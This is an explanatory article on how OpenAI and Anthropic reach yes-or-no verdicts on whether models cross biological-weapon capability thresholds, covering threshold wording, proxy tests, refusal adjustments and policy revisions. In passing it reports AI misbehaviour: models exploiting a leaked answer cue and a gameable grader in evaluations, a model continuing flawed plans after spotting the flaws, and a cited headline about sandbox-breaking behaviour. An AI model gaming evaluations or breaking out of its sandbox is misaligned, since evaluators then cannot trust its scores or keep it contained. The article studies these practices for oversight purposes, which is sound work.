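# Yes-or-No Verdicts on Whether an AI Model Has Crossed a Biological Capability Threshold

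## What a capability verdict says and who issues it

A capability verdict is a public statement by an AI developer that one of its models has or has not reached a capability level. A capability level is a written description of what a model must be able to do, or help someone do, before the developer applies stronger safeguards. Developers have written levels for hacking, for AI that speeds up AI research, and for help with biological and chemical weapons.

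Two verdicts from autumn 2026 show the form that biological capability verdicts take. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it had "determined" both "meet" its High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter post by thezvi, quotes this wording from the release documents. About its higher level, Critical, OpenAI wrote only that it was "beginning to prepare" for a model to cross it in biology. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. On its Transparency Hub, which briefly summarizes each model, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it deployed Opus 5.5 "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities" and that the model does not reach the higher level, CB-2.

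Each verdict is a yes-or-no judgment on whether a named model has reached a written capability threshold, and a yes commits the developer to certain safeguards.

A capability verdict applies to a trained model, which may be released in several forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic offers the same underlying model to everyone as Fable, with strong biology safeguards, and to organisations that apply for access as Mythos. Both have the same capability and so share any verdict on it, but a member of the public and an approved laboratory get very different help. A yes therefore does not mean that an ordinary customer can obtain the dangerous assistance. Most biologists will notice the verdict only when a different model answers them. Fable's automated filters block most biology research tasks, and Claude Opus 5 answers instead, according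 to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### The levels as they now stand

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, defines High and Critical. Severe here means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" assistance is help beyond what novices would have with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which excludes laypeople but still covers a great many people.

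A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable in severity to the gravest class of agents listed by the CDC, the US public health agency. It also reaches Critical if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI associates High with more frequent attacks by non-state groups using known agents, and Critical with events that could kill millions.

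A yes also places obligations on OpenAI that a no does not. After a yes at High, OpenAI must have misuse safeguards of a matching standard in place before it releases the model, and must protect the model itself against theft. After a yes at Critical, the 2025 text commits OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. According to a footnote in the same text, OpenAI gives priority to biological tests, because biological threats can be more severe, and uses the results as indicators for the whole "biological and chemical" category, so the chemical half of a verdict relies on biological evidence.

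Anthropic has a similar pair of levels, which it describes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 when it can functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a recent update to the threshold for novel weapons, so verdicts from before and after the update may not mean quite the same thing.

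OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 describe nearly the same person with nearly the same aim. The upper levels, Critical and CB-2, match less well. OpenAI's first condition for Critical is that the model makes an expert capable of something new, whereas under CB-2 the model stands in for the expert. OpenAI's second condition, a full cycle of work without human intervention, has no counterpart in Anthropic's short version. The verdicts "not Critical" and "not CB-2" are therefore not interchangeable, though both are reassuring.

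Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels." Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift in set reference scenarios to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind describes these people by their resources, while OpenAI and Anthropic describe them by their training.

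### Uplift and proxy tests

All of these levels are about uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with the model than without it. The direct way to measure uplift for High would be to recruit people with basic technical training, give half of them the model, and count how many in each half produced a biological weapon. Nobody can run that trial, because it would be a crime and would do the most harm if the model had crossed the threshold. A direct test for Critical would be even worse, because a positive result would mean that someone had created a new threat.

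Developers therefore use proxy tests, harmless tasks whose scores stand in for the ability they cannot test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the model that preceded GPT-6.2 Astra, describes one such test for Critical, in which Astra had to predict the results of an academic experiment that poses no danger to people. OpenAI concedes that the task is "not directly threat relevant", but argues that good predictions need a complex understanding of biology, and that a more advanced form of that understanding could help someone design a pathogen. It set an indicative threshold, the score at which it would count the test as evidence for Critical, of 9.40 on an error measure where lower is better. Astra scored 13.13, and a helpful-only model, a test version without the trained refusals, scored 12.58.

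That result is fairly solid evidence that Astra was poor at that kind of prediction. It is weaker evidence about whether Astra had reached Critical, because no experiment has checked the expert judgement that links the harmless skill to the dangerous one. A model might do badly at the proxy and still be useful to a weapons maker in some way the test does not measure, or do well at the proxy and still fail at everything practical.

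Tests of knowledge have a similar gap. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model's score on a test of practical virology knowledge as about 61%, compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6%. This large difference matters to anyone who expects a model's knowledge to be the obstacle. But the High level concerns what a novice manages to do with the model's answers, which a knowledge test doesn't measure.

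Some developers get closer to measuring uplift by watching people work. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams of specialists carry out demanding research exercises with the model in a limited time. In one biological exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, according to passages of Anthropic's report reproduced in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. This approximates a measure of uplift by comparing time with the model to time without it, but the time without it is an estimate, and the participants' answers are opinions given just after they had used the tool. Because the participants were specialists, the exercise is relevant to CB-2 but provides little evidence about novices.

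### The verdicts of late 2026

The table lists OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest biological verdicts as of December 2026. It includes the verb each verdict uses because the verbs differ more than a plain yes or no would suggest.

| Model | Date | Level and answer | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (OpenAI) | November 2026 | High: yes | "meet" | thezvi, quoting OpenAI |
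| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | CB-2: no | "not trigger" (thezvi's wording) | thezvi |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | October 2026 | CB-1: yes; CB-2: no | "treat" as "meeting"; "does not" | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | CB-1: yes; CB-2: no | "treating it as having"; "does not reach" | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | CB-1: yes; CB-2: no | "we judge that the model has"; "falls short of" | Anthropic |

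OpenAI's wording on biological capability has become firmer over time. In July 2025 it decided to "treat" the launch of ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could act on the web for its user, as High in biology and chemistry. It called this a precaution, saying it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. A year later, in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company was still "treating" its models as High. By November 2026 it had "determined that" they "meet" the threshold. The verdict alone does not show whether the new wording reflects better evidence or only a decision to stop hedging about a classification that every recent flagship had anyway.

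The same shift happened faster in cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. In the system card on 3 September, OpenAI used a third verb, stating that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold. Both statements triggered stronger safeguards, although the first was about the limits of OpenAI's knowledge and the second was about the model.

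Verdicts also vary in how precisely they identify the model. *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, from the Polish outlet Geekweek, reports that when OpenAI put a GPT-6.2 model into ordinary ChatGPT conversations, it issued a separate verdict for that model and specified the version of 23 November. The date at least lets outsiders tell which model the verdict covered if the company later updates the product.

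### Who decides, and who only tests

The developer issues the verdict on its own model. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, approves the threat models behind the levels and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

Outside groups take part as testers. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It chose its own methods, though OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of the model. In biology, SecureBio found "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change". According to thezvi, another outside group, Sequitur Research, ran its own evaluation and found large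 improvements. Neither finding was a verdict. OpenAI had to weigh them against each other and against its own tests, and its final verdict of "High" does not show that the two groups disagreed.

### The verdict without its card

A verdict usually appears in a system card, which can be long. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts on the tests for High in biology, the tests for Critical, further informational assessments and the safeguards. A patient reader can use these to form an independent view, within limits, but most people see much less. The Argentine news site Infobae, in *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), covered biology in one sentence, reporting that the models also reach the High threshold. It left out all the scores, disagreements between testers and caveats for lack of space, not to conceal them.

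Developers withhold some biological evidence because the findings themselves can be dangerous, which is not true of most other company secrets. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of the model without its biological safeguards would provide sensitive, non-public ideas about threats. They worked in a secure environment and shared no details beyond the testing group. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces what OpenAI made public: the set-up, a warning that publishing specific findings could itself pose a risk, and the experts' overall conclusion that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". Readers can ask who the experts were and whether two are enough, but they cannot check the evidence and can only decide whether to trust the conclusion.

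As models become more capable, developers will withhold more of their evaluation evidence, because a responsible developer would be least willing to publish a test that revealed a real and novel danger. The practical question is how much readers can conclude from the model's name, the capability level, a yes or no, and whatever trust the developer has earned.

Two models can receive the same verdicts even when their developer judges their biological abilities to be different. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and its cheaper companion, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in the same month, and found that both had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. Yet it judges Sonnet's abilities in the development of novel weapons to be "well below" those of Opus, and it gave the two models different safeguards. Sonnet has the automated filters that Anthropic had already used for the earlier Opus 5, while Opus 5.5 has broader ones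 that also limit biology research with both beneficial and harmful uses.

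## How the wording of a level decides what the verdict means

A yes-or-no verdict is only as precise as the wording of the level it refers to. Each biological level is defined in a sentence or two, sometimes with footnotes, and the definition depends mostly on words such as "meaningful" and "significantly", which are matters of degree with no unit. Two evaluators could agree on everything a model can do and still reach opposite verdicts because they interpret one word differently. Developers also revise these definitions, so a "no" under the new wording may answer a different question from an earlier "no".

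### What High leaves open

OpenAI defined the help in High relative to the tools of 2021, but did not specify how much help is "meaningful". Help might be meaningful because it raises a novice's chance of success, or because it takes months off the work. The verb "enables" favours the stricter reading, under which the model has to help people succeed who would otherwise have failed, and saving time for someone who would have succeeded anyway does not count. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI says it tracks only "net new" harms, and it treats an outcome as new if it was not previously possible at that scale, by that kind of actor or for that cost. A model that only made an attack cheaper would pass that test.

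The definition also does not specify how many novices the model must help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review published in the newsletter AI Lab Watch soon after OpenAI released the text, noted that it is unclear whether High means enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a million people fit OpenAI's definition of a novice and that ten of them want to carry out an attack. If the model enables every novice, it enables all ten. If it enables 0.01% of novices, it enables a hundred people, and the chance that any of the ten is among them is about one in a thousand. This assumes that would-be attackers are average novices, but they would probably try harder, which would raise the figure. The 0.01% reading fits badly with the more frequent attacks that OpenAI associates with High, since enabling so small a share of novices would hardly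 change how often attacks happen. But nobody can convert that risk into a percentage of novices without estimating how many people would try, and the definition includes no such estimate.

So a reader of the November verdict on GPT-6.2 Astra knows that OpenAI thinks the model enables novices, but not whether it enables only a rare gifted one or nearly all of them. The review also notes that the framework gives no details of the capability tests. In practice, the meaning of High depends heavily on which tests OpenAI runs and how it interprets the results.

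### The rewording of CB-2

Anthropic has worded its level for novel weapons at least three ways in fourteen months. It sets its levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. In March 2025, according to the policy's public page, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, dropped the earlier reference to states. A model reached the level if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. The weapons had to have the potential for damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

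Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps a sentence introduced in Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026. Under this wording, a model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to developing novel weapons with catastrophic potential. This means a well-resourced team could use the model to take a weapon all the way from design to deployment, where it would otherwise have to recruit "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". According to three footnotes, "small number" means, for example, hundreds, the team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes, and "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Another defines catastrophic harm as consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19".

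The new condition on help is harder to meet, because a model can double the speed of an expert team without making any expert unnecessary. The condition on harm is easier to meet, because damage on the scale of COVID-19 is now enough, whereas the old text required far more. The change of team probably matters least. A team with more money needs less from the model, which if anything makes the level easier to reach, but the footnote describes people who would also fit "expert-backed" and perhaps "moderately resourced". Whether the new level is harder for a given model to reach therefore depends on whether the model falls short in replacing experts or in the severity of the weapons it could help with.

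### The verdict on Mythos 5

The first hard case came fourteen days later, on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

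In the body of the card, Anthropic (2026) placed the model "near the border" of the threshold. The strongest evidence for a yes came from a research-planning exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with someone expert in using language models, had 16 hours to produce a research strategy. Three pairs included a specialist in the field and three had only a generalist. Two of the three generalist pairs did better than every specialist pair on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. The exercise bears directly on the new wording because it tests whether a generalist with the model can stand in for a specialist, but it had only three pairs in each group.

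Other evidence supported a verdict of no. Across several exercises, reviewers found that the model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas they considered new. It tended to accept whatever plan the user supplied, sometimes continuing even after it had detected flaws. Anthropic also could not test in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work. It concluded that Mythos 5 does not replace most forms of world-class expertise, although replacement "may now be possible in a few areas". It also concluded that the model can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing novel weapons and materially raise their chances of success.

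Under version 3.3, this finding gives a narrow no. The level requires that the model remove the need for a world-leading specialist from the whole project, and replacing one in a few areas does not meet that requirement.

Mythos 5 probably met version 3.1's condition on help, though this is an inference because Anthropic issued its verdict against version 3.3. Version 3.1 required that the model could "significantly help" threat actors. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 can "significantly uplift" them, and it is hard to think of a model that could do one and not the other. The finding concerned well-resourced actors, whereas version 3.1 mentioned moderately resourced ones, but only as an example.

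It is less clear whether the finding meets the old condition on harm. Version 3.1 required weapons that could do damage far beyond COVID-19, while the finding concerns novel weapons in general, which need only match COVID-19 under the new text. Someone applying version 3.1 strictly could still have answered no by arguing that the model's help did not extend to weapons that much worse than COVID-19. But Anthropic's published reasons are about expertise, not severity, so on this reading the old text gives either a yes or a no that someone still has to justify.

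### A clarification or a moved trigger

Anthropic holds that the level did not really change. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, dated two days after version 3.3 took effect, prints the old and new texts side by side and describes the change as "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". Anthropic also believed that the arguments in its past system cards for a "no" under the old text would support a "no" under the new one.

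That assurance covers only a model that received a no under version 3.1 and would keep it under version 3.3. Mythos 5 is the opposite case, since it received a no under version 3.3 and might not have received one under version 3.1. If the rewording only clarified what Anthropic had always meant, a model should get the same verdict under both versions, but Anthropic did not claim that.

The policy's change log is less definite that the update was a clarification. There Anthropic wrote that the update "revises" the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", while it had called most of its April changes "clarificatory in nature". The update could be both a revision and a clarification if the old sentence poorly described the threat Anthropic was concerned about. Arguably it did. Any good research tool significantly helps an expert team, so the old condition on help might eventually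 have applied to every capable scientific assistant.

Critics have said that the change moved the trigger. In its coverage of Anthropic's August Risk Report, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) compared "significantly help" with "functionally substitute". It then noted Anthropic's position that the company's models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. The article left out the condition on harm, which Anthropic had loosened, and so made the change look more one-sided than it was.

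*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the Mythos 5 card on the forum LessWrong, argued that the model had probably crossed "the real CB-2", meaning the danger that motivates the policy, whatever the technical definition. If so, this undercuts Anthropic's stated reason for the rewording, which was that the new sentence tracks the danger better. The review bases its claim on the planning exercise and the time it saved. It does not address Anthropic's evidence that the model had weak ideas and poor judgement, so "probably" seems too strong. The review also credited Anthropic with good decisions on safeguards so far.

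We can't tell from the dates why Anthropic changed the wording. It was presumably testing Mythos 5 while it prepared the new text, but that overlap would have occurred whether it wanted to avoid a yes or had just learned from the tests that the old sentence was a bad one.

A yes verdict would have changed less for users than one might expect. Anthropic plans to extend its CB-1 protections to a wider range of uses for a model that crosses CB-2, and it largely did this for Mythos 5 anyway. It added new filters on advanced biology research to Fable 5 and reserved the model's full biological abilities for vetted users.

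A yes would have made a larger difference to what Anthropic had to account for. Its policy requires its periodic Risk Reports to discuss whether it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching safety standard. The CB-2 standard includes a strong argument that threat actors would not become much more dangerous by stealing the model. Anthropic recommends this standard to the whole industry and does not promise to meet it alone. Meeting it would probably require security at about level 4 on the scale of the research organisation RAND. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic conceded that a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of accessing the model's unsafeguarded biological abilities, for instance by theft. After a yes, Anthropic would have had to discuss that concession in relation to a standard it appears not to meet.

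### A yes at High and a yes at CB-1

The same care applies across companies. High and CB-1 look alike in summary, but their full wording differs in nearly every part.

| Part of the sentence | OpenAI's High | Anthropic's CB-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Help | "meaningful" assistance that "enables" | "significantly help" |
| Compared with | tools available in 2021 | no baseline in the text |
| Person | anyone with a basic *relevant* technical background | individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree |
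| Act | "create" | "create/obtain and deploy" |
| Weapon | "known" biological or chemical threats | weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |

Each difference allows a model to cross one level and not the other. A model that halves the time a group of science graduates needs for something they would have managed without it significantly helps them, so it could cross CB-1, but it does not cross High on the strict reading of "enables". A model that lets a novice make a known agent but doesn't help them use it crosses High on the plain wording. Whether it crosses CB-1 is doubtful, because Anthropic's sentence joins making and deploying with "and".

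CB-1's missing baseline matters more as models improve. OpenAI counts everything that AI has added since 2021, including help that people could already get from an ordinary chatbot in 2023. Under CB-1, evaluators have to choose what to compare the model with, and a strict choice could turn a yes into a no. Anthropic's earlier definition specified the comparison. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the policy's 2024 version, reproduces that definition, which compared full access to the model with the online resources of 2023, for people with funding and up to a year but no specialist expertise. It also covered help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon, so help with one stage was enough. Read literally, the current text requires more. CB-1 has therefore changed too, though with much less attention than CB-2 received.

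Short summaries leave out most of these differences. Anthropic's one-line description of CB-1 in the Mythos 5.1 card uses the words "meaningfully" and "known", which are close to OpenAI's vocabulary but do not appear in the policy's definition. It also omits the definition's references to deployment and catastrophic damage. Someone who compared only the two companies' summaries would conclude that a yes means the same thing at both, which the policies do not support. This confusion would do the most harm with a smaller model close to the threshold, where the companies might give opposite verdicts on equally capable models.

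### What a verdict has to cite

Anthropic's system cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 applied version 3.1 of the policy, and those for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 applied version 3.3. All four models received a no at CB-2. A table of these verdicts would not show that the question changed between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

Verdicts are comparable only if each one cites the policy version and the exact text of the level, including footnotes. In CB-2, the footnotes contain the only figures and the only baseline. Anthropic named the version in the body of the Mythos 5 card, writing that the model falls short of "the specific threshold in version 3.3". The executive summary, which more people read, has only the label CB-2 and a few words of explanation.

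A reader who knows the version number can look up the exact wording, because Anthropic keeps every edition since 2023 on its website, with marked-up changes for most of them. Nobody could know from the label alone that there are different editions to check.

When a developer rewords a level between two releases, it can also judge the next model against both the old and new wording. One more sentence in the Mythos 5 card, giving the verdict under version 3.1, would have told readers whether Anthropic thought the May rewording had changed the verdict.

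## How test results become a verdict

Even a well-worded level needs a procedure that turns a model's test results into a yes or a no. OpenAI detailed its procedure in the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra. It chose proxy tests for each level, set an indicative threshold for each test, ran the model and adjusted the scores for refusals. It then counted the scores above their thresholds, considered that count alongside outside testers' findings, and decided that Astra was High in biology but not Critical.

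The result is a count of tests, three out of four for High and none out of four for Critical, but people made judgements at every step, and some of those judgements changed the count.

### Choosing the proxy tests

The choice of tests depends on a guess about what currently stops people from making a biological weapon. For High, OpenAI supposes that one of the main obstacles is learning laboratory skills, especially the tacit knowledge that people pick up through practice and rarely write down. Its four High tests therefore measure how well a model solves problems that come up in laboratory work.

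High scores on these tests matter less if the main obstacle lies elsewhere. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) report that sceptics of the risk point to manual skill, which written advice can't supply, and to well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. They found that developers' tests barely covered access to laboratories, if at all. They also thought that the sceptics might overrate manual skill, and that the tests covered enough of the process to make the danger hard to rule out.

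For the Critical threshold, OpenAI named two obstacles: thinking of new threats and designing them. All four Critical tests are about design. The model has to predict the results of laboratory experiments on proteins, on how viruses interact with their hosts, or on how the two evolve together. Three of the tests use unpublished data, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers. None of the tests measures how original a model's ideas are, which OpenAI later asked two experts to judge in GPT-6.2 Astra.

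The set of tests also changes between models. In July 2026 OpenAI used three Critical tests for GPT-5.6. It replaced two of them for Astra, but ran the old ones a last time to report what was wrong with them. In one, a label in the software environment revealed that each question had exactly one right answer, and some interim versions of the model detected this. In the other, a computer model of biology graded the answers, so an AI model could gain points by copying the grader's mistakes. Astra was below the threshold on both, so if OpenAI had kept them, Astra would have reached the threshold on none of six tests.

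### Setting the thresholds

The thresholds for the High tests come from experts who answered the same questions. The table gives each threshold, where OpenAI got it, and whether Astra scored above it when refusals counted as wrong and when they counted as right.

| Skill tested | Threshold | Basis | Above it, refusals wrong | Above it, refusals right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 36 virologists, about the 80th percentile | yes | yes |
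| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | 19 scientists with doctorates, 80th percentile | no | no |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | the experts' most common answers | no | yes |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 12 scientists with doctorates, 80th percentile | yes | yes |

An expert at the 80th percentile did better than about 80% of the experts who took the test. This is an odd comparison to use for a capability level that concerns novices. The reasoning is presumably that a model that solves laboratory problems better than most specialists could help a novice as a specialist would. No novice took any of these tests, so the scores can't show whether that is true. The groups of experts were also small. In a group of 12, the 80th percentile depends on the third- and fourth-best scores.

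For the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI set the threshold at the score someone would get by giving the experts' most common answer to every question. Pooling answers cancels out many individual mistakes, so this score is usually harder to beat than a single good expert's. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives 80% for the pooled answers and 63% for the 80th percentile of experts. Astra scored 63.33% before any adjustment for refusals, so it would have been about level with the threshold if OpenAI had used the 80th percentile, as it did for the other three tests. Because OpenAI used the higher figure, the result depended on the adjustment. OpenAI also called the 54% on the published-protocols test a consensus baseline in the GPT-5 card but the 80th percentile in the Astra card.

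OpenAI wrote that setting thresholds for the three new Critical tests was "difficult". It relied on internal discussion, a survey of 14 outside experts and, for one test, a simple statistical baseline. It called the approach preliminary and expects to change the thresholds as it learns more.

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI explains why it prefers high thresholds for such tests. A biological project has many steps, and one unreliable step can make the whole project fail. If a project has ten steps and each succeeds half the time, all ten succeed about once in a thousand attempts. If each succeeds 90% of the time, that rises to about 35% of attempts. OpenAI therefore expects a real change in what people can do only when the success rate per step is fairly high. This reasoning is weaker where a step is easy to repeat, because someone who can try ten times doesn't need a high success rate on each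 try. High thresholds also mean that a model could make an expert's work much easier and still be below all of them.

Some thresholds are hard for outsiders to interpret. In one trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the threshold at five times the score of people who had only the internet, and those people scored 25%. Ho and Berg pointed out that this puts the threshold at 125%, which makes sense only if scores can go above 100%, and that Anthropic had not specified the range of possible scores.

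### Adjusting for refusals

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some biology questions or answer them only in part. A refused question earns no points on a test, so refusals make a model look less able than it is. To correct for this, OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which gives an upper estimate of what the model could have scored.

On the 60-question tacit-knowledge test, the adjustment raised Astra's score from 63.33% (38 correct answers) to 90% (54) by counting 16 refusals or partial answers as correct. The threshold is 48 correct answers. Without the adjustment, Astra is below the threshold on this test, and the High count falls from three of four to two of four.

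Counting all 16 as correct is generous, but Astra needed only ten of them to reach 48. It answered 38 of the other 44 correctly, or about 86%, so it would probably have got ten unless the questions it refused were much harder than the rest. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. That method would give Astra about 86% here, also above the threshold. Counting this test towards High is reasonable, although it depends on a guess about questions the model did not fully answer.

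A helpful-only model would have answered most of these questions. OpenAI reported results from a helpful-only model for the three new Critical tests, but relied on the adjustment for the High tests. The helpful-only version isn't always stronger. On one Critical test, the ordinary Astra did slightly better, and OpenAI put that result in its table.

The adjustment makes it harder to compare models over time. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some High tests, and OpenAI attributed most of the resulting jump in scores to safety training. Training a model to be more cautious can therefore raise its adjusted score without increasing its knowledge of biology.

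The adjusted score is an upper estimate only in how it treats refusals. OpenAI cautioned that its evaluations as a whole give a lower bound on ability, because better prompting, further training or longer runs could reveal more.

### From four scores to one word

Three of the four scores were above their thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High". It did not give a rule for how many scores are enough. Two would probably have led to the same verdict, since OpenAI had classified models as High on less evidence in 2025, but readers could not infer that from the count. The tests also measure related skills. A model that is good at one kind of laboratory problem tends to be good at the others, so three high scores are weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

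Two of the three come from the tests on tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols, which OpenAI thinks may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher on them. In July, GPT-5.6 scored lower than its predecessor GPT-5.5 on both, and OpenAI suggested that saturation and noise could explain the drop. Astra answered only about half of the questions on unpublished protocols correctly before adjustment, so OpenAI presumably means that scores have stopped rising, not that they are near the maximum.

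A test in this state can't distinguish a new model from the last one, and if scores have settled above the threshold, every new model will pass. That is a good reason to retire it, and OpenAI is considering retiring both tests. If it dropped them without replacing them, Astra's count would be one of two.

Ho and Berg found in 2025 that public biology tests saturate quickly. They also argued that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is highly ambiguous because written questions leave out much of real laboratory work. If they are right, a count of zero out of four is more informative than three out of four.

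OpenAI also drew on tests by outside groups, earlier uplift studies in laboratories, and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. It added that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion" about High. It isn't clear how much weight OpenAI gave any of this evidence relative to the count. In July, for example, SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.6 could provide "substantial uplift to some actors", including laboratory experts with limited computing experience, while the Critical count stood at none of three. The two findings are compatible, because Critical requires much more than substantial help, but the count does not reflect SecureBio's finding.

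OpenAI described the verdict in several ways within one card. It wrote that it had "determined that Astra reaches" High, that it was "treating" Astra as High, and that it was doing so as a precaution. Quoting only the first phrase would make the verdict look like a firm finding. OpenAI's negative verdict, that Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical", is also about how to treat the model, and is a more careful claim than that Astra lacks the ability.

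### Expert judgement at CB-2

Anthropic decides CB-2 with far less counting. The table of contents of its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists sections on expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and several automated tests for CB-1, but only one automated test for CB-2. More than a dozen experts took part in the red-teaming. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the card by hugobowne, reports that their median rating of the model's uplift was 2 on a scale that goes up to 4, which corresponds to a "force multiplier" that saves meaningful time but does not consistently produce new insights.

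Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold because the model had trouble with open-ended scientific reasoning, often could not tell workable approaches from unworkable ones, and favoured complicated solutions over practical ones. In one uplift trial, laboratory plans that people made with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. None of the plans was complete. Opus 4.5 did better than its successor, so a difference of one failure may not mean much.

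Experts' ratings were again important for Mythos 5.1 in September. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports a consensus that the model could do most steps but left narrow gaps. Some experts rated it as high as a knowledgeable specialist, but none thought it a world-leading expert. CB-2 is about replacing world-leading specialists, so these ratings match its wording much more closely than a score on a prediction task would. But they depend heavily on who the experts are and what they try, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that most of the determination relies on such human-run exercises.

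OpenAI and Anthropic differ partly in when they use expert judgement. OpenAI also needs expert judgement for Critical, but it uses much of that judgement to set thresholds, which it can do before it sees a model's score. Anthropic's experts judge the model after seeing what it can do. Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for a developer to rationalise a convenient answer, provided that it doesn't revise the threshold afterwards. Judging afterwards, however, lets experts consider abilities and failures that nobody thought to test for.

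Anthropic has relied on judgement at the upper level since at least November 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.5. It could not rule out on benchmarks alone that the model had reached the next level, then called ASL-4. It used expert judgement and internal surveys to conclude that the model had not, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* by the blogger dave-engineer (2025). That account covers the levels for weapons and for automated AI research together, and the surveys may have been mainly about AI research. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the next model, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision but wrote that the process was "breaking down" and was not on track to reliably get the right answer for a future Opus 5.

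### When a developer cannot rule out a level

A developer may test a model and still be unable to tell whether it has crossed a level. The verdict must be yes or no, so the developer has to pick one. In 2025 both companies faced this situation at their lower biological levels, and both chose to act as if the answer were yes, a practice called precautionary classification.

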